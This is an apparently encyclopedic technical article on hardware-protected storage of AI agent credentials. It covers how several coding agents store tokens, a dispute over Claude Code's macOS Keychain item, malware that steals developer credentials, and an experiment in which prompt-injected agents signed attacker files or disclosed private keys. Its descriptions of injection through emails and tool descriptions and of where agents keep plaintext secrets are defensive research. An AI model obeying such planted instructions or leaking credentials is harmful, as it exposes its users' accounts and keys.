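# Hardware-Protected Storage of AI Agent Credentials

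## What agents must keep secret, and what security hardware can do about it

Hardware-protected storage of AI agent credentials means keeping an agent's keys and tokens in a security chip, a dedicated key-storage device or an isolated part of a processor, rather than in ordinary files and memory. An AI agent is a program driven by a language model that reads content, calls tools and uses services on someone's behalf. Those services require the agent to authenticate, so it needs credentials such as a key for a model provider, a token for a code-hosting site and sometimes a key that controls money.

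Ordinary programs also need credentials, and engineers have had decades to work out where to store them. Agents pose a new problem because the text they read can change what they do. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent may follow them. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) note in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* that agents' private keys are usually stored in plain configuration files, in the user's SSH folder or in a container's memory, and that any tool the agent calls can read whatever the agent can.

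Vault software offers only partial protection. It keeps the secret out of those files, but it hands over the raw key at the moment of use, and the key then sits in memory that a sufficiently privileged program can read. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that no software-only design removes this exposure. They are right, but the risk depends on which machine holds the key, because code on the agent's laptop cannot read another machine's memory.

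### Bearer secrets and key pairs

An agent's credentials fall into two groups, according to what the agent sends when it uses them.

| Credential | Typical use by an agent | What the agent sends | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Calling a model provider or cloud service | The key itself | Bearer secret |
| OAuth access token | Acting on a user's account for a limited time | The token itself | Bearer secret |
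| OAuth refresh token | Getting new access tokens | The token itself | Bearer secret |
| SSH key | Logging in to servers, pushing code | A signature | Key pair |
| Signing key | Signing commits, documents and software releases | A signature | Key pair |
| Wallet key | Authorising cryptocurrency payments | A signature | Key pair |

A bearer secret works for whoever holds a copy. The term comes from OAuth, the standard by which people let a program act on their account without giving it their password. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same way, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. The program sends the token in a header of each web request. In the RFC's sample reply, the access token lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token. A thief who takes only that access token can use it for an hour at most, but one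 who takes the refresh token may be able to keep getting new ones. API keys are also bearer secrets, and are often just long random strings with no expiry date.

With a key pair, the service holds only the public key. To authenticate, the agent's side signs a fresh value with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. Someone who records this exchange, called proof of possession, gains little because the next login will need a signature over a different value.

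Services can also combine the two. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, ties a token to a key pair when the authorization server issues it. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how each request then carries the token plus a small statement signed with the private key. The statement covers the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier, a hash of the token and, if the server wants one, a value the server chooses. A copied token is useless without the private key. This also protects against malicious servers, because OAuth requires the client to disclose its token to every server it calls, and any of them could otherwise replay it elsewhere. But an agent's owner can use DPoP only if the service supports it. If the service accepts only a plain API key, a chip on the agent's machine can't give that key the same protection.

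### What the hardware does

The most basic operation is to create a non-exportable key, a private key that the device will use on request but will not release. The device generates the key pair internally and gives out only the public half. Some devices can also import an existing key, which is less secure because a copy may survive wherever the key came from. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, 2026), a draft standard from the security company WinMagic, points out that operators replace software keys frequently because someone may have copied them, and that this reason for replacing keys goes away if copying is impossible.

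Signing happens inside the device. The program sends it the data, or a hash of the data, along with a reference to the key, and receives a signature. The usual interface is PKCS#11, in which the reference is a number valid only in the current session. A TPM can also encrypt ("wrap") a key so that only that TPM can decrypt it, which allows the wrapped key to be stored on an ordinary disk. *Trusted by Design*, a talk on Windows sign-in credentials at the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, lists several wrapped key files that an administrator can copy but cannot use without the chip.

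Sealing looks similar but gives much less protection. Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals* describes it as encrypting a key or other data so that the TPM will decrypt it only while certain measurements of the machine match the values recorded earlier. The measurements are hashes of the software that started the computer. Each component hashes the next one and records the result in the TPM before running it, so malware that loads during startup cannot erase the record that it ran. An API key can be sealed this way, but when the measurements match, the TPM returns it to ordinary memory. BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, relies on the TPM to withhold the disk key unless the machine starts normally. However, Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* warns that while the computer waits at the sign-in screen, an attacker may be able to read the released key from memory by plugging in a device with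 direct memory access.

The remaining operation, attestation, produces a signed statement from the hardware about where a key lives or what code is running. A TPM can sign its current measurements for a remote server to check. The manufacturer's certificate for a key built into the TPM lets the server tell a real chip from malware imitating one. A TPM can also attest to a key, so that a certificate authority can confirm the key is inside a TPM before issuing a certificate. Windows deliberately stops measuring once the system has started, so the statement does not cover which applications are in use or what text an agent has read.

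### Where the hardware is found

A hardware security module (HSM) is a dedicated, tamper-resistant device that stores keys and performs operations with them. Banks and certificate authorities keep HSMs in racks, but a developer is more likely to use one through a cloud service, where a program sends a hash over the network and gets a signature back. The program must first authenticate to that service, often with a bearer token, so the agent's machine still holds a credential that a thief could use. Someone who stole the token could request signatures from anywhere until it was revoked, but would never obtain the key.

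Most office computers already contain one kind of security hardware, the trusted platform module (TPM). It began as a separate chip on the motherboard, and some newer machines build the same functions into the chipset. Windows 11 requires a TPM, but according to TROOPERS, many Windows 10 machines and Windows servers still do not use one. Cloud virtual machines often have a virtual TPM, which is software. Intel's *Trusted Platform Modules and Measured Boot* (2025) explains that it typically runs in the hypervisor, the layer that runs the virtual machines.

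An enclave is memory and code that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the main versions: Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to GPU memory. Customers mostly get enclaves as "confidential" virtual machines from cloud providers. Unlike the other devices in this section, an enclave runs whatever program its owner puts in it.

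Despite its name, Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate security processor in iPhones and recent Macs. It handles Face ID and Touch ID data, and apps can also keep keys in it. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* explains that to use a key from the keychain, Apple's encrypted store for passwords and keys, an app must briefly copy the unencrypted key into memory. The Secure Enclave avoids that copy, but it supports only NIST P-256 keys and cannot import existing ones. The P-256 restriction rules out RSA keys, the Ed25519 keys that many developers use for SSH, and the standard account keys of Bitcoin and Ethereum.

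Secure elements are small tamper-resistant chips in phones, bank cards, USB security keys and the hardware wallets that hold cryptocurrency keys. Many USB keys and wallets add a button or a screen, so the device can require a person to press or read something before it signs.

### One push, two credentials

Suppose a coding agent has fixed a bug and is about to push the change to a hosting service over HTTPS, using an access token. In the most favourable case, a TPM has sealed the token on disk.

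1. The agent runs the push command. Git, the version-control program, needs a username and password for the host and asks a helper program. Git notes that some hosts accept an access token in place of the password.
2. The helper asks the TPM to unseal the token. The measurements match, and the TPM returns the token to the helper's memory.
3. The helper passes the token to Git in plain text.
4. Git places the token in the request. Encryption hides it from the network, and the server decrypts the request, reads the token and checks it.

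By the end, the token has been in the memory of two local programs and one remote server. This was unavoidable because the service required the string itself. Sealing protected the token only while it was on the disk. An attacker does not need to search memory to find it. According to Git's manual, the command `git credential fill` prints the username and password as text, and an agent with a command line can run it. An enclave would help only if the program making the request also ran inside it, so that the memory in step 3 was no longer readable from outside.

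Now the owner creates a signing key in a chip, registers its public half with the host, and switches the project to an SSH address.

1. The agent runs the same push command. The SSH program sets up an encrypted connection to the server, and in doing so computes a session identifier unique to that connection.
2. SSH assembles a message. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *RFC 4252*, specify its contents: the session identifier, the user name, the service, the login method, the type of key and the public key.
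3. The chip signs the message and returns the signature.
4. SSH sends the signature. The server checks that the public key belongs to an authorised user and that the signature is valid, and lets the agent in.

The private key has never been in the computer's memory. The signature has, but it covers this session's identifier and can't be used to open another connection. SSH also has a password method, which sends the password itself through the encrypted connection, so the protocol supports both kinds of credential. The chip does not protect the connection after login. The connection's encryption keys and the code going through it are in ordinary memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can follow the session.

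The owner could also use the same key to sign the commit, the record of the change. An existing SSH login key can be used for signing too, according to GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. GitHub never has the private half of the key, so it cannot re-sign a user's commits when it rewrites them during some kinds of merge.

### Theft and misuse in place

In the second push, the chip signed because the agent's computer sent it a request. It would also have signed if a malicious email had prompted the push. Standards for key-holding software have long distinguished between stealing a key and getting its holder to use it. *RFC 9987*, published in May 2026 by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, covers programs that hold SSH keys for a user (called "SSH agents", though no AI is involved). Their main purpose is to stop an attacker with access to the program from copying the keys,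 but this may not stop the attacker from "stealing use of those keys". Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in DPoP. Hostile code cannot extract a non-exportable key, but it can use the key to sign anything while the client is online.

Preventing theft is still valuable, because a stolen key works from any machine, at any hour, until somebody notices and revokes it. If the attacker can only use the key on the victim's device, that device must be on and reachable, and the attacker loses access when the owner removes the malware or stops the agent. The owner can also require approval before the key is used. The IETF protocol lets a user require confirmation for each use, and Apple lets an app require a fingerprint or face scan. Approval suits a person who logs in a few times a day better than an agent that is supposed to work through the night.

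The two overlap somewhat, because brief misuse can leave the attacker with something that works elsewhere. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who generates DPoP statements with future dates on a bank computer and then uses them on another machine. A server can prevent this by requiring each statement to include an unpredictable value that the server supplies. They also describe hostile code that quietly obtains new tokens tied to the attacker's own key, which then work without the victim's device. Even a single use can do serious harm, since one signature can send a payment or make a malicious software release look genuine.

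For agents, key misuse is harder to prevent than key theft. Sambrook and Sovio argue that moving a key into hardware changes the attacker's task from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key." An agent tricked this way is a confused deputy, a component with legitimate authority that it is manipulated into using on someone else's behalf.

### The attackers

Whether hardware helps depends on who is attacking, and published designs do not all consider the same attackers. Sambrook and Sovio exclude a compromised operating system kernel and physical attacks on the device. Forough and colleagues focus mainly on attacks by whoever runs the infrastructure.

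The attacker with the least access can only plant text in a document the agent reads or in the description of a tool it uses, and can run code only by getting the agent to run it. That is enough to steal a token from a file the agent can open, but if the key is in a chip, the injected text can at most get the chip to sign something with it.

Same-user code is any program running under the same operating-system account as the agent, such as a malicious software package that the agent installed. Operating systems do little to separate one user's programs from each other, so this code can usually read the agent's files. It can often reach the key-holding software too. The manual for OpenBSD's *ssh-agent(1)* describes the connection point to its key-holding program as "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user". Making a key non-exportable prevents this code from copying it,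 but does not prevent the code from using it unless the owner adds a confirmation step.

An administrator, or an attacker who has taken over the operating system, can read the memory of every ordinary program and imitate any of them. On Windows machines without a TPM, TROOPERS calls it trivial for such an attacker to steal the credentials that sign a user in to Microsoft's cloud. Keys wrapped by a TPM are useless on another machine, but the attacker can still request new access tokens on the original one.

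Attackers with physical access range from someone who steals a laptop to a laboratory with probes. Sealing is most useful against physical access, because a disk removed from the machine is unreadable without the TPM. A PIN adds protection because Windows configures the TPM to lock after 32 wrong guesses and then allow one more every ten minutes. Tamper-resistant chips are designed to resist laboratory attacks, though to varying standards.

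The cloud operator controls the hypervisor beneath a rented virtual machine and can read that machine's memory unless the processor prevents it. A virtual TPM in the same hypervisor does not protect secrets from the operator, though it may help against attackers inside the virtual machine. Enclaves are hardware designed to keep the operator out. Before releasing a secret, its owner can use remote attestation to check that the expected code is running in a genuine enclave. But if that code is an agent, the enclave does not protect it from malicious instructions in the documents it reads.

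## How coding agents store credentials today: Claude Code and its peers

The popular coding agents log in to their makers' services with bearer secrets, so they have no private key for a chip to hold. They differ in where they store the secret and whether the agent can read it.

### Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal. It logs the user in through a browser and receives two OAuth tokens. The access token expires after about an hour, according to Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a review of 14 AI tools. The refresh token lasts much longer. Anthropic rotates refresh tokens, so a thief who uses a stolen one may eventually invalidate the victim's copy, but the thief will already have access by then.

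Claude Code stores the tokens in a different place on each operating system, according to Anthropic's *Authentication* as it stood in late November 2026. On a Mac, it puts them in the Keychain. On Linux, it writes them to a plaintext file that only the file's owner can read or change. On Windows, it writes a similar file in the user's profile folder, which by default only that user's account can access.

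File permissions of this kind keep out other users of the computer, but not code running under the owner's account, which includes the shell commands an agent runs. In June 2026, Anthropic added a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading credential files (Anthropic, 2026). If the owner turns it on, the setting helps protect credentials from an agent that follows injected instructions, but not from malware running outside the sandbox.

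If Claude Code can't save a login to the macOS Keychain, for instance because the Keychain is locked during a remote SSH session, it saves the login in the plaintext file it would use on Linux. It has no such fallback for API keys, so a login that would create one fails until the Keychain is writable.

Netwrix found a worse case on Windows machines that run WSL, the built-in Linux environment. By default, WSL mounts the Windows disk with permissions that let everyone read everything, so any Linux process can read a file that Windows restricts to one user.

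Automated jobs can't log in through a browser, so Anthropic offers a one-year OAuth token for them. Claude Code prints the token once without saving it, and the user copies it into an environment variable. Anthropic limits the token to model requests, so a thief could use the victim's subscription from any machine for up to a year but could not open a remote-control session. Netwrix therefore overstates the danger when it warns that a stolen copy gives "unrestricted shell execution" if the job runs without permission prompts. Organisations with a vault can instead give Claude Code a script that fetches a short-lived key, but the key still reaches the program's memory.

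### Copilot, Codex, OpenClaw and NemoClaw

| Tool | Where it keeps credentials by default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain on Macs, plaintext file on Linux and Windows | A script that fetches a key from elsewhere |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | The operating system's keychain | Plaintext file, with the user's consent, if there is no keychain |
| Codex | Plaintext file | The keychain, if the user selects it |
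| OpenClaw | Plaintext files | References to secrets held elsewhere, if the user sets them up |
| NemoClaw | A gateway outside the agent's sandbox | Environment variables, for some commands |

Copilot's command-line tool has the most careful default of the four tools that give the agent's program a real token. On a Linux server with no keychain, it asks the user before writing the token to a plaintext file. But GitHub warns that certain environment variables silently override the stored token, so a developer who set one for another program may be running Copilot with that variable's token without knowing it.

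Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Authentication* lists three ways it can store credentials: in a file, in the operating system's credential store, or in an automatic mode that uses the credential store if there is one and the file otherwise. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows that the default is the file. For machines without a browser, OpenAI suggests logging in on another computer and copying the file over. This works because the tokens aren't tied to the computer that obtained them, so a thief who copied the file could use them too.

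OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and connects to more than 20 messaging services, including WhatsApp and Slack, so it holds more kinds of credentials than a coding tool does. According to Netwrix, it stores model-provider logins, WhatsApp sessions and the token that controls access to its own gateway in separate plaintext files, with no keychain integration. Users can opt to replace these values with references to an environment variable, another file or a password manager, but the old plaintext remains until they run the migration.

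NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents inside a sandbox, has changed the most. In April 2026, NVIDIA still documented storing credentials in a plaintext file without keychain support, and NVIDIA's *Where does an AI coding agent store its API keys* (2026) repeated that description in June. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* now describes a design in which the user's keys go to a gateway outside the sandbox and the agent gets placeholders. A proxy replaces the placeholders with the real keys in outgoing requests. NVIDIA's command-line tools can list the names of stored credentials but cannot read their values.

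This gateway is a broker, a separate program that holds a secret and makes requests on the agent's behalf. A malicious document can't make the agent reveal a key it has never had, and a hostile package installed in the sandbox finds only placeholders. Either can still cause requests to be sent through the proxy, which adds the real key to any request the sandbox's network rules allow. During setup, NVIDIA's NemoClaw also searches the running sandbox for the raw web-search key and doesn't report the sandbox as ready if it finds it.

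Upgrading does not always remove the old file. NemoClaw deletes an entry only after verifying that the gateway has the same value, and it leaves entries it doesn't recognise. This sensibly protects against losing a key, but live credentials may remain in plaintext months after an upgrade.

### Tokens for connected tools

Coding agents often store credentials that are more valuable than their own logins. Developers connect agents to other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and each connection needs a credential. A single MCP configuration file may hold a GitHub token, a Slack token and a production database password, so anyone who reads the file can access all three services.

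Claude Code also saves the tokens it gets when a user logs in to an MCP server through a browser. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that version 2.1.257 on Linux kept the access tokens for several servers in the same plaintext file as Claude Code's own login. SecretSpec makes a competing way to store secrets, but its finding matches Anthropic's published storage rules. SecretSpec objects that Anthropic describes MCP tokens as "stored securely" when only file permissions protect them on Linux, and argues that users should be able to choose which secret store Claude Code uses. Codex lets users move its MCP tokens to the system keychain.

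Some of these files are also copied off the computer. Netwrix reports that Cline, a coding agent for the VS Code editor, keeps its MCP settings in an unencrypted file that the editor's sync feature uploads to GitHub's cloud. Claude Code has a project-level MCP file that teams are meant to share through version control. If a developer commits this file with a token in it, deleting the token later does not remove it from the project's history.

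Netwrix cites a count by the security company Trend Micro, in which 48% of 19,402 MCP server implementations recommended storing credentials in plaintext. In its conclusion, Netwrix misstates this as almost half of MCP servers storing credentials that way. Some users will have ignored the recommendations, and others will have pasted tokens into plaintext files for servers that recommended something better. The figure shows that insecure advice is common, but it doesn't measure how many working credentials are exposed.

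### What a keychain protects

Netwrix recommends that toolmakers use the operating system's keychain: Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows, and services such as GNOME Keyring on Linux. A keychain is an encrypted store managed by a system service. The user's login normally unlocks it, and programs then request the items they need from the service.

Encryption protects the items while the store is locked. Someone who steals the disk, finds an old backup or logs in to another account on the same computer gets only ciphertext. A keychain also helps prevent accidents such as committing credentials to a code repository or attaching them to a bug report.

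When a program asks the keychain for an API key, the keychain returns the key itself. The secret is then in ordinary memory, as it is after a TPM unseals it, and any program that obtained it can send it anywhere. With a non-exportable key, the program would get only a signature. Cloudflare uses such a key for devices that register with its client software. The device's TPM or Secure Enclave holds the private key, and Cloudflare rejects requests without the matching certificate, so a thief who copies the device's API token to another computer can't use it there. None of the five agents' own logins has this protection, and a better keychain could not add it.

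Keychains also differ in how they decide which programs can read an item. Netwrix's statement that the encryption key protecting VS Code extensions' secrets is available to "any user-level process" seems too broad on a Mac. VS Code and Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, both use a storage feature of Electron, a framework for desktop apps. Silverfort's *Skipping the lock* reports that when another program tried to read Claude Desktop's key, macOS stopped it and asked for the user's password. Netwrix's point about malicious VS Code extensions is stronger, because they run inside the editor without a sandbox, so checking which application is requesting the key does little to stop them.

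### The dispute over Claude Code's Keychain item

In July 2026, the identity-security company Silverfort published research criticizing Claude Code's command-line tool for lacking the protection that Claude Desktop had. Each item in the Mac Keychain has a list of programs that can read it without the user's approval. By default, the list includes the program that created the item. Claude Code created its item through one of Apple's general-purpose command-line tools, so the Keychain recorded Apple's tool as the trusted reader. Any program can run that tool, so any program running under the same user account could read the item without a password or fingerprint prompt.

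One such read returned the access token, the refresh token and the tokens for connected MCP servers. Silverfort confirmed this on version 2.1.185 and thought other versions were very likely affected.

Claude Desktop keeps its tokens in an encrypted file and stores only the encryption key in the Keychain. Only the application signed by Anthropic can read that key without a prompt. Silverfort confirmed that the command-line program also has a developer signature, so Anthropic could have protected its credentials the same way.

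Silverfort reported the problem on 25 June. Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes later as out of scope, saying that it fully trusts processes running as the user and that a lock between them adds no meaningful boundary. Silverfort asked for a second look on 2 July and sent Anthropic a draft of its article on 22 July. Two days later Anthropic replied that it had no factual corrections and still did not consider this a vulnerability, but that it planned to tighten access to the item as an extra layer of defence. These replies are known only from Silverfort's account. Expert Insights asked Anthropic for comment but had received no answer when it published *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026).

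Silverfort does not call the behaviour a vulnerability either, and it accepts that the attacker must already be running code in the user's account. The two sides disagree only about how much protection a password prompt gives once that has happened.

Anthropic's best argument is that hostile code in the user's account could obtain or use the token despite a password prompt. According to Expert Insights' summary, the code could wait for Claude Code to use the token, or capture the password as the user types it. It could also start Claude Code and give it instructions. Claude Code would then read its own keychain item, which macOS would allow. On this view, the prompt makes users feel safer without changing what an attacker can do, and the effort should go into keeping hostile code out of the account.

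Silverfort can answer that many attackers don't stay long enough to do any of this. A typical credential stealer arrives in a malicious download or a package's install script, copies what it can and exits. Against the version Silverfort tested, it would get a refresh token that works from another computer, without the user noticing. With Claude Desktop's arrangement, the user would see an unexpected password prompt. Some people would enter the password anyway, and a stealer could try to trick them with a fake prompt of its own. Still, a good share of these thefts would fail, including almost all of those on unattended machines.

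Anthropic's argument holds for persistent malware, which the prompt would delay by perhaps a day. A program that stays for weeks can record the user's keystrokes, or change the user's settings so that a tampered copy of Claude Code starts instead of the real one.

Silverfort has the better case overall, since one-shot stealers are common and Anthropic has already built the fix for another product. Anthropic's plan to tighten access suggests that it also sees some value in restricting it. The change may inconvenience users of legitimate software, though. ai_usagebar, a small program that shows how much of a Claude subscription the user has consumed, reads Claude Code's login from the Keychain on Macs (in *creds.rs*). If Claude Code were the only program that could read the item silently, programs like this would trigger the same prompt as a stealer. Anthropic's November documentation identifies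 the Keychain as the storage location but doesn't specify which programs can read the item, so a Mac user can't learn from it whether Anthropic has tightened access.

Silverfort also claims, less convincingly, that the plaintext files on Linux and Windows have one advantage over the Mac's Keychain, because security software can watch for programs that open them. This is true only on machines where such software is installed and configured to watch these files. Silverfort also explains how defenders can watch for suspicious Keychain reads on a Mac, which weakens the contrast.

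Silverfort's test of Anthropic's gateway for companies is more useful. The gateway keeps the company's cloud key off employees' laptops and limits each session to about an hour. Silverfort set one up, copied the credential from a Mac's Keychain and used it on a second machine. The time limit did not help, because the refresh credential was stored with the access token. Once stolen, it kept producing new sessions and would have done so until the company disabled the account. The second machine did have to reach the company's private network, a requirement that would stop some outsiders.

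### Thefts from developers' machines

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used build tool for JavaScript projects. When developers installed one, a script collected tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallet files and posted them in public repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts. The attack, known as "s1ngularity" after the name of those repositories, exposed 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

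The script also looked for AI command-line tools, including Claude Code, and instructed them to search the disk for secrets. This complicates the case for the Keychain lock. A Keychain prompt would have hindered a script that tried to copy Claude Code's login, but this script started the agent, which logged in as usual. The attackers could therefore use the login to steal other credentials without copying it.

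The Shai-Hulud worm followed in September 2025 and spread through the same package registry, npm. It searched each infected machine for credentials and used any publishing tokens it found to release infected versions of the victim's other packages. Developers who installed those were infected in turn, and the worm reached more than 500 packages. Storing the publishing credential as a non-exportable key would not have stopped the spread by itself, because the worm published from the victims' machines. The registry would also have had to require something the worm could not supply, such as a person's touch on a security key for each release.

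Accounts of OpenClaw's security problems in early 2026 often merge two separate events. In one, an email containing hidden instructions got an agent to disclose a private key. This attack ran no code of its own and relied entirely on the agent's ability to read files. In the other, an infostealer, ordinary malware that collects passwords and files, ran on a user's computer and copied their OpenClaw configuration without needing the agent.

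The emailed instructions and the infostealer call for different defences. OpenClaw hides secrets when an agent requests its configuration in the normal way, but Netwrix notes that an agent with file or shell tools can open the files directly. Moving the secrets to a gateway like NemoClaw's would have left the agent with none to disclose in response to the emailed instructions. It would help against an infostealer only if the malware could not read the gateway's own store. Attackers can easily find files that remain in plaintext, because each tool uses the same path on every installation. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) describes a toolkit for security testers that already lists where Codex, Claude Code and two other agents keep these files.

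## A signing device as an agent's tool: the PKCS#11 keystore experiment

If the OpenClaw user in the email attack had kept the private key in a chip, the agent could not have disclosed it, but the attacker could still have used the email to tell the agent to sign something. Sambrook and Sovio, who work on hardware security at Huawei in Helsinki, built a system to find out how often such an instruction would work and what would prevent it. They gave agents a signing device as an MCP tool, fed them hostile text and counted how often the agents signed the wrong document.

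### How software asks a device for a signature

PKCS#11 dates from 1995 and gives programs the same interface to very different devices. OASIS, which maintains the standard, describes how it works in its *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025). The program loads a library, which presents each smart card, TPM or HSM as a "token". The program opens a session with the token and logs in, usually with a PIN. It then searches for the key it needs, and the library returns a handle, a number that identifies the key in each signing request.

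A handle contains no part of the key and refers to it only within the program that obtained the handle, so a thief gains nothing by copying it. In an example from OASIS, two programs connected to the same token each have an object handle 7, but the handles refer to different objects.

Each key also has attributes, which are mostly yes-or-no settings. A key marked "sensitive" cannot leave the device in readable form. A key whose "extractable" setting is off cannot leave even in encrypted form. The device should not let anyone reverse either choice.

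PKCS#11 does much less to limit how a program uses a key. According to OASIS, a user who has logged in "may perform any operation supported by the token". If the PIN passes through the operating system, a hostile program there can capture it. Such a program can also change commands on their way to the device. The standard does not require hardware, since the "device" can be an ordinary process on a server. Most of the Huawei experiment used SoftHSM, a software emulator of this kind.

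### The confused deputy

The term comes from an incident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a Tymshare compiler that had permission to write in a system folder so that it could save usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

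Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using when it wrote a file. His solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have needed a capability for the billing file to direct the output there.

A signing service can have the same problem without any language model. In 2012, Adobe discovered that attackers had used its signing service to sign malicious programs. In a statement reproduced in SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th*, Adobe confirmed that nobody had extracted the private key from the HSM. The attackers had taken over a build server that was allowed to request signatures. Adobe also said, in a part of the statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), that it believed the attackers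 had requested signatures through the same protocol as its legitimate software.

Programmers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy once they find the flaw. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that they can do this for language models. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them. He calls such models "inherently confusable" and recommends using fixed checks that involve no model to limit what the system can do. Most of the Huawei design follows this advice, but the one part that relies on a model's judgement turned out to be easy to fool.

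### One request through five layers

Sambrook and Sovio place an enforcement server between the agent and the device. The agent has six tools, which let it list keys, read a file, fetch a web page, and sign a file, an email or a Git commit. The server has other tools for starting sessions, recording approved documents and approving pending requests, but only a trusted program run by the operator can call them. An agent that has read hostile text therefore can't use these tools to approve its own request.

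Two Git commits illustrate the process. In the first, the operator has reviewed an exact patch and asks the agent to commit it unchanged. In the second, the operator asks the agent to find and fix a bug, so nobody knows the commit's content in advance. The reviewed patch goes through all five layers as follows.

1. When the operator sets up the system, the server registers the agent's public key and the tools it may use. Unregistered programs can't open a session.
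2. The agent opens a session using a key that works only once. The server issues an encrypted token containing the agent's identity, its permissions, a limit on the number of signatures, an expiry time and the exact words of the user's request. The agent cannot change those words later.
3. The server applies fixed rules. Before the agent started, the operator's program computed a SHA-256 hash of the approved content, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and recorded it with the server. When the agent requests a signature, the server hashes what the agent submitted and compares the two. If they differ, it refuses within a millisecond.
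4. A second language model acts as a judge. It compares the user's original words with a short description of the request: the tool, the key, the file name, the size and the start of the hash. It can approve the request, block it or refer it to a person.
5. The server passes the data and the key's handle to the device, which returns a signature.

The bug fix goes through registration and session setup in the same way, but the server has no recorded hash to compare against. It applies its other fixed rules and consults the judge. If the judge doesn't block the request, the server holds it until a person approves it. If nobody responds in time, the server refuses the request.

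The recorded hash works similarly to Hardy's capability, because it identifies one document and authorises its signature in a single step. The agent can't substitute another document by giving it a suitable name. This works only if the operator records the hash before the agent reads anything hostile. Sambrook and Sovio suggest the same approach for payments, with the operator fixing the amount and the recipient before the agent opens the invoice.

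The server also tracks whether the agent has read untrusted material. If the agent fetches a web page, the server marks the session, and any later signature needs a person's approval even if the hash matches. Reading a local file does not mark the session, on the assumption that the operator controls the folder. That's a poor assumption for a coding agent, since a software project often contains files written by strangers. The bug fix would need a person's approval anyway because of the missing hash, so the gap matters mainly if the operator has turned off the hash rule.

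The Git part of the prototype is unfinished. A real commit record includes a reference to the previous commit and the time, neither of which is fixed when the operator approves the patch. The prototype therefore signs only a hash of the project's files and the commit message, and Git could not verify the result as a commit signature. Sambrook and Sovio describe the rest as deployment work. They are probably right, but the work is necessary because, without the reference to the previous commit, the same signature would be valid for those files and that message anywhere in the project's history.

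### 144 attacks, with and without the checks

The main trials used documents rather than commits. The user asked the agent, in one of three wordings, to sign a contract. The agent came across a message, written as if by the user, that contained an extra task to do first, which was either to sign one of three wrong files or to read out a private key. Sambrook and Sovio took the wording of this message from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They ran each of the 12 combinations of request and extra task four times on each of three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), both with and without the full system, for 144 trials in each condition. In every trial with the full system, the server already had the contract's hash.

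| Attacker's goal | Set-up without the checks | Successes without the checks | Successes with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different document signed | Signing device, checks off | 16 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Get another file signed before the real task | Signing device, checks off | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Obtain the private key | Plaintext key file, no device | 8 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| All goals | | 26 of 144 (18.1%) | 0 of 144 |

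The most important result, in the first two rows, is that the agents signed the attacker's file in 18 of 108 trials even though the key was behind the PKCS#11 interface throughout. Keeping the key in the device did not prevent these signatures, because each request came through a valid session.

For the key-theft trials, Sambrook and Sovio removed the signing device and gave the agent access to a folder containing the private key in a plaintext file. The agent had no such file in the protected trials. The 18.1% therefore combines trials with and without the signing device, and the figure for an agent with the device and no checks is 16.7%. They did not run the theft attack with the device on and the checks off, but it would almost certainly have failed because none of the agent's tools returns a key.

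These percentages don't predict how often a real agent would be fooled, because the system prompt told all the models to follow every instruction from users and tools without refusing. Even so, the models varied a lot. Qwen signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 substitution trials but never disclosed the key, while DeepSeek signed the wrong one only once and disclosed the key in 6 of 12 trials. The pooled results leave out a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which followed the injected instructions in 1 of 48 trials. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the checks, which have nothing to stop if the model ignores the attack, but it raises the average.

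Zero successes in 144 trials gives a 95% confidence interval with an upper bound of 2.6%. That interval doesn't mean much here, because many of the protected trials probably did not test the protection: the models followed the attacker only 26 times without it. But a hash comparison gives the same answer every time, so more trials of the same kind should also produce zero successes. The remaining risk comes from situations the trials did not include, such as an attacker who alters the contract before the operator approves it.

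Sambrook and Sovio also put hostile instructions in a tool's description, as a malicious MCP server could. With three such descriptions, gpt-oss-120b signed the attacker's file in all 9 trials, DeepSeek in 8 and Qwen in none. When the server had the correct hash, all of these attacks failed too. The check examines only what the agent submits, so it doesn't matter where the bad instruction came from.

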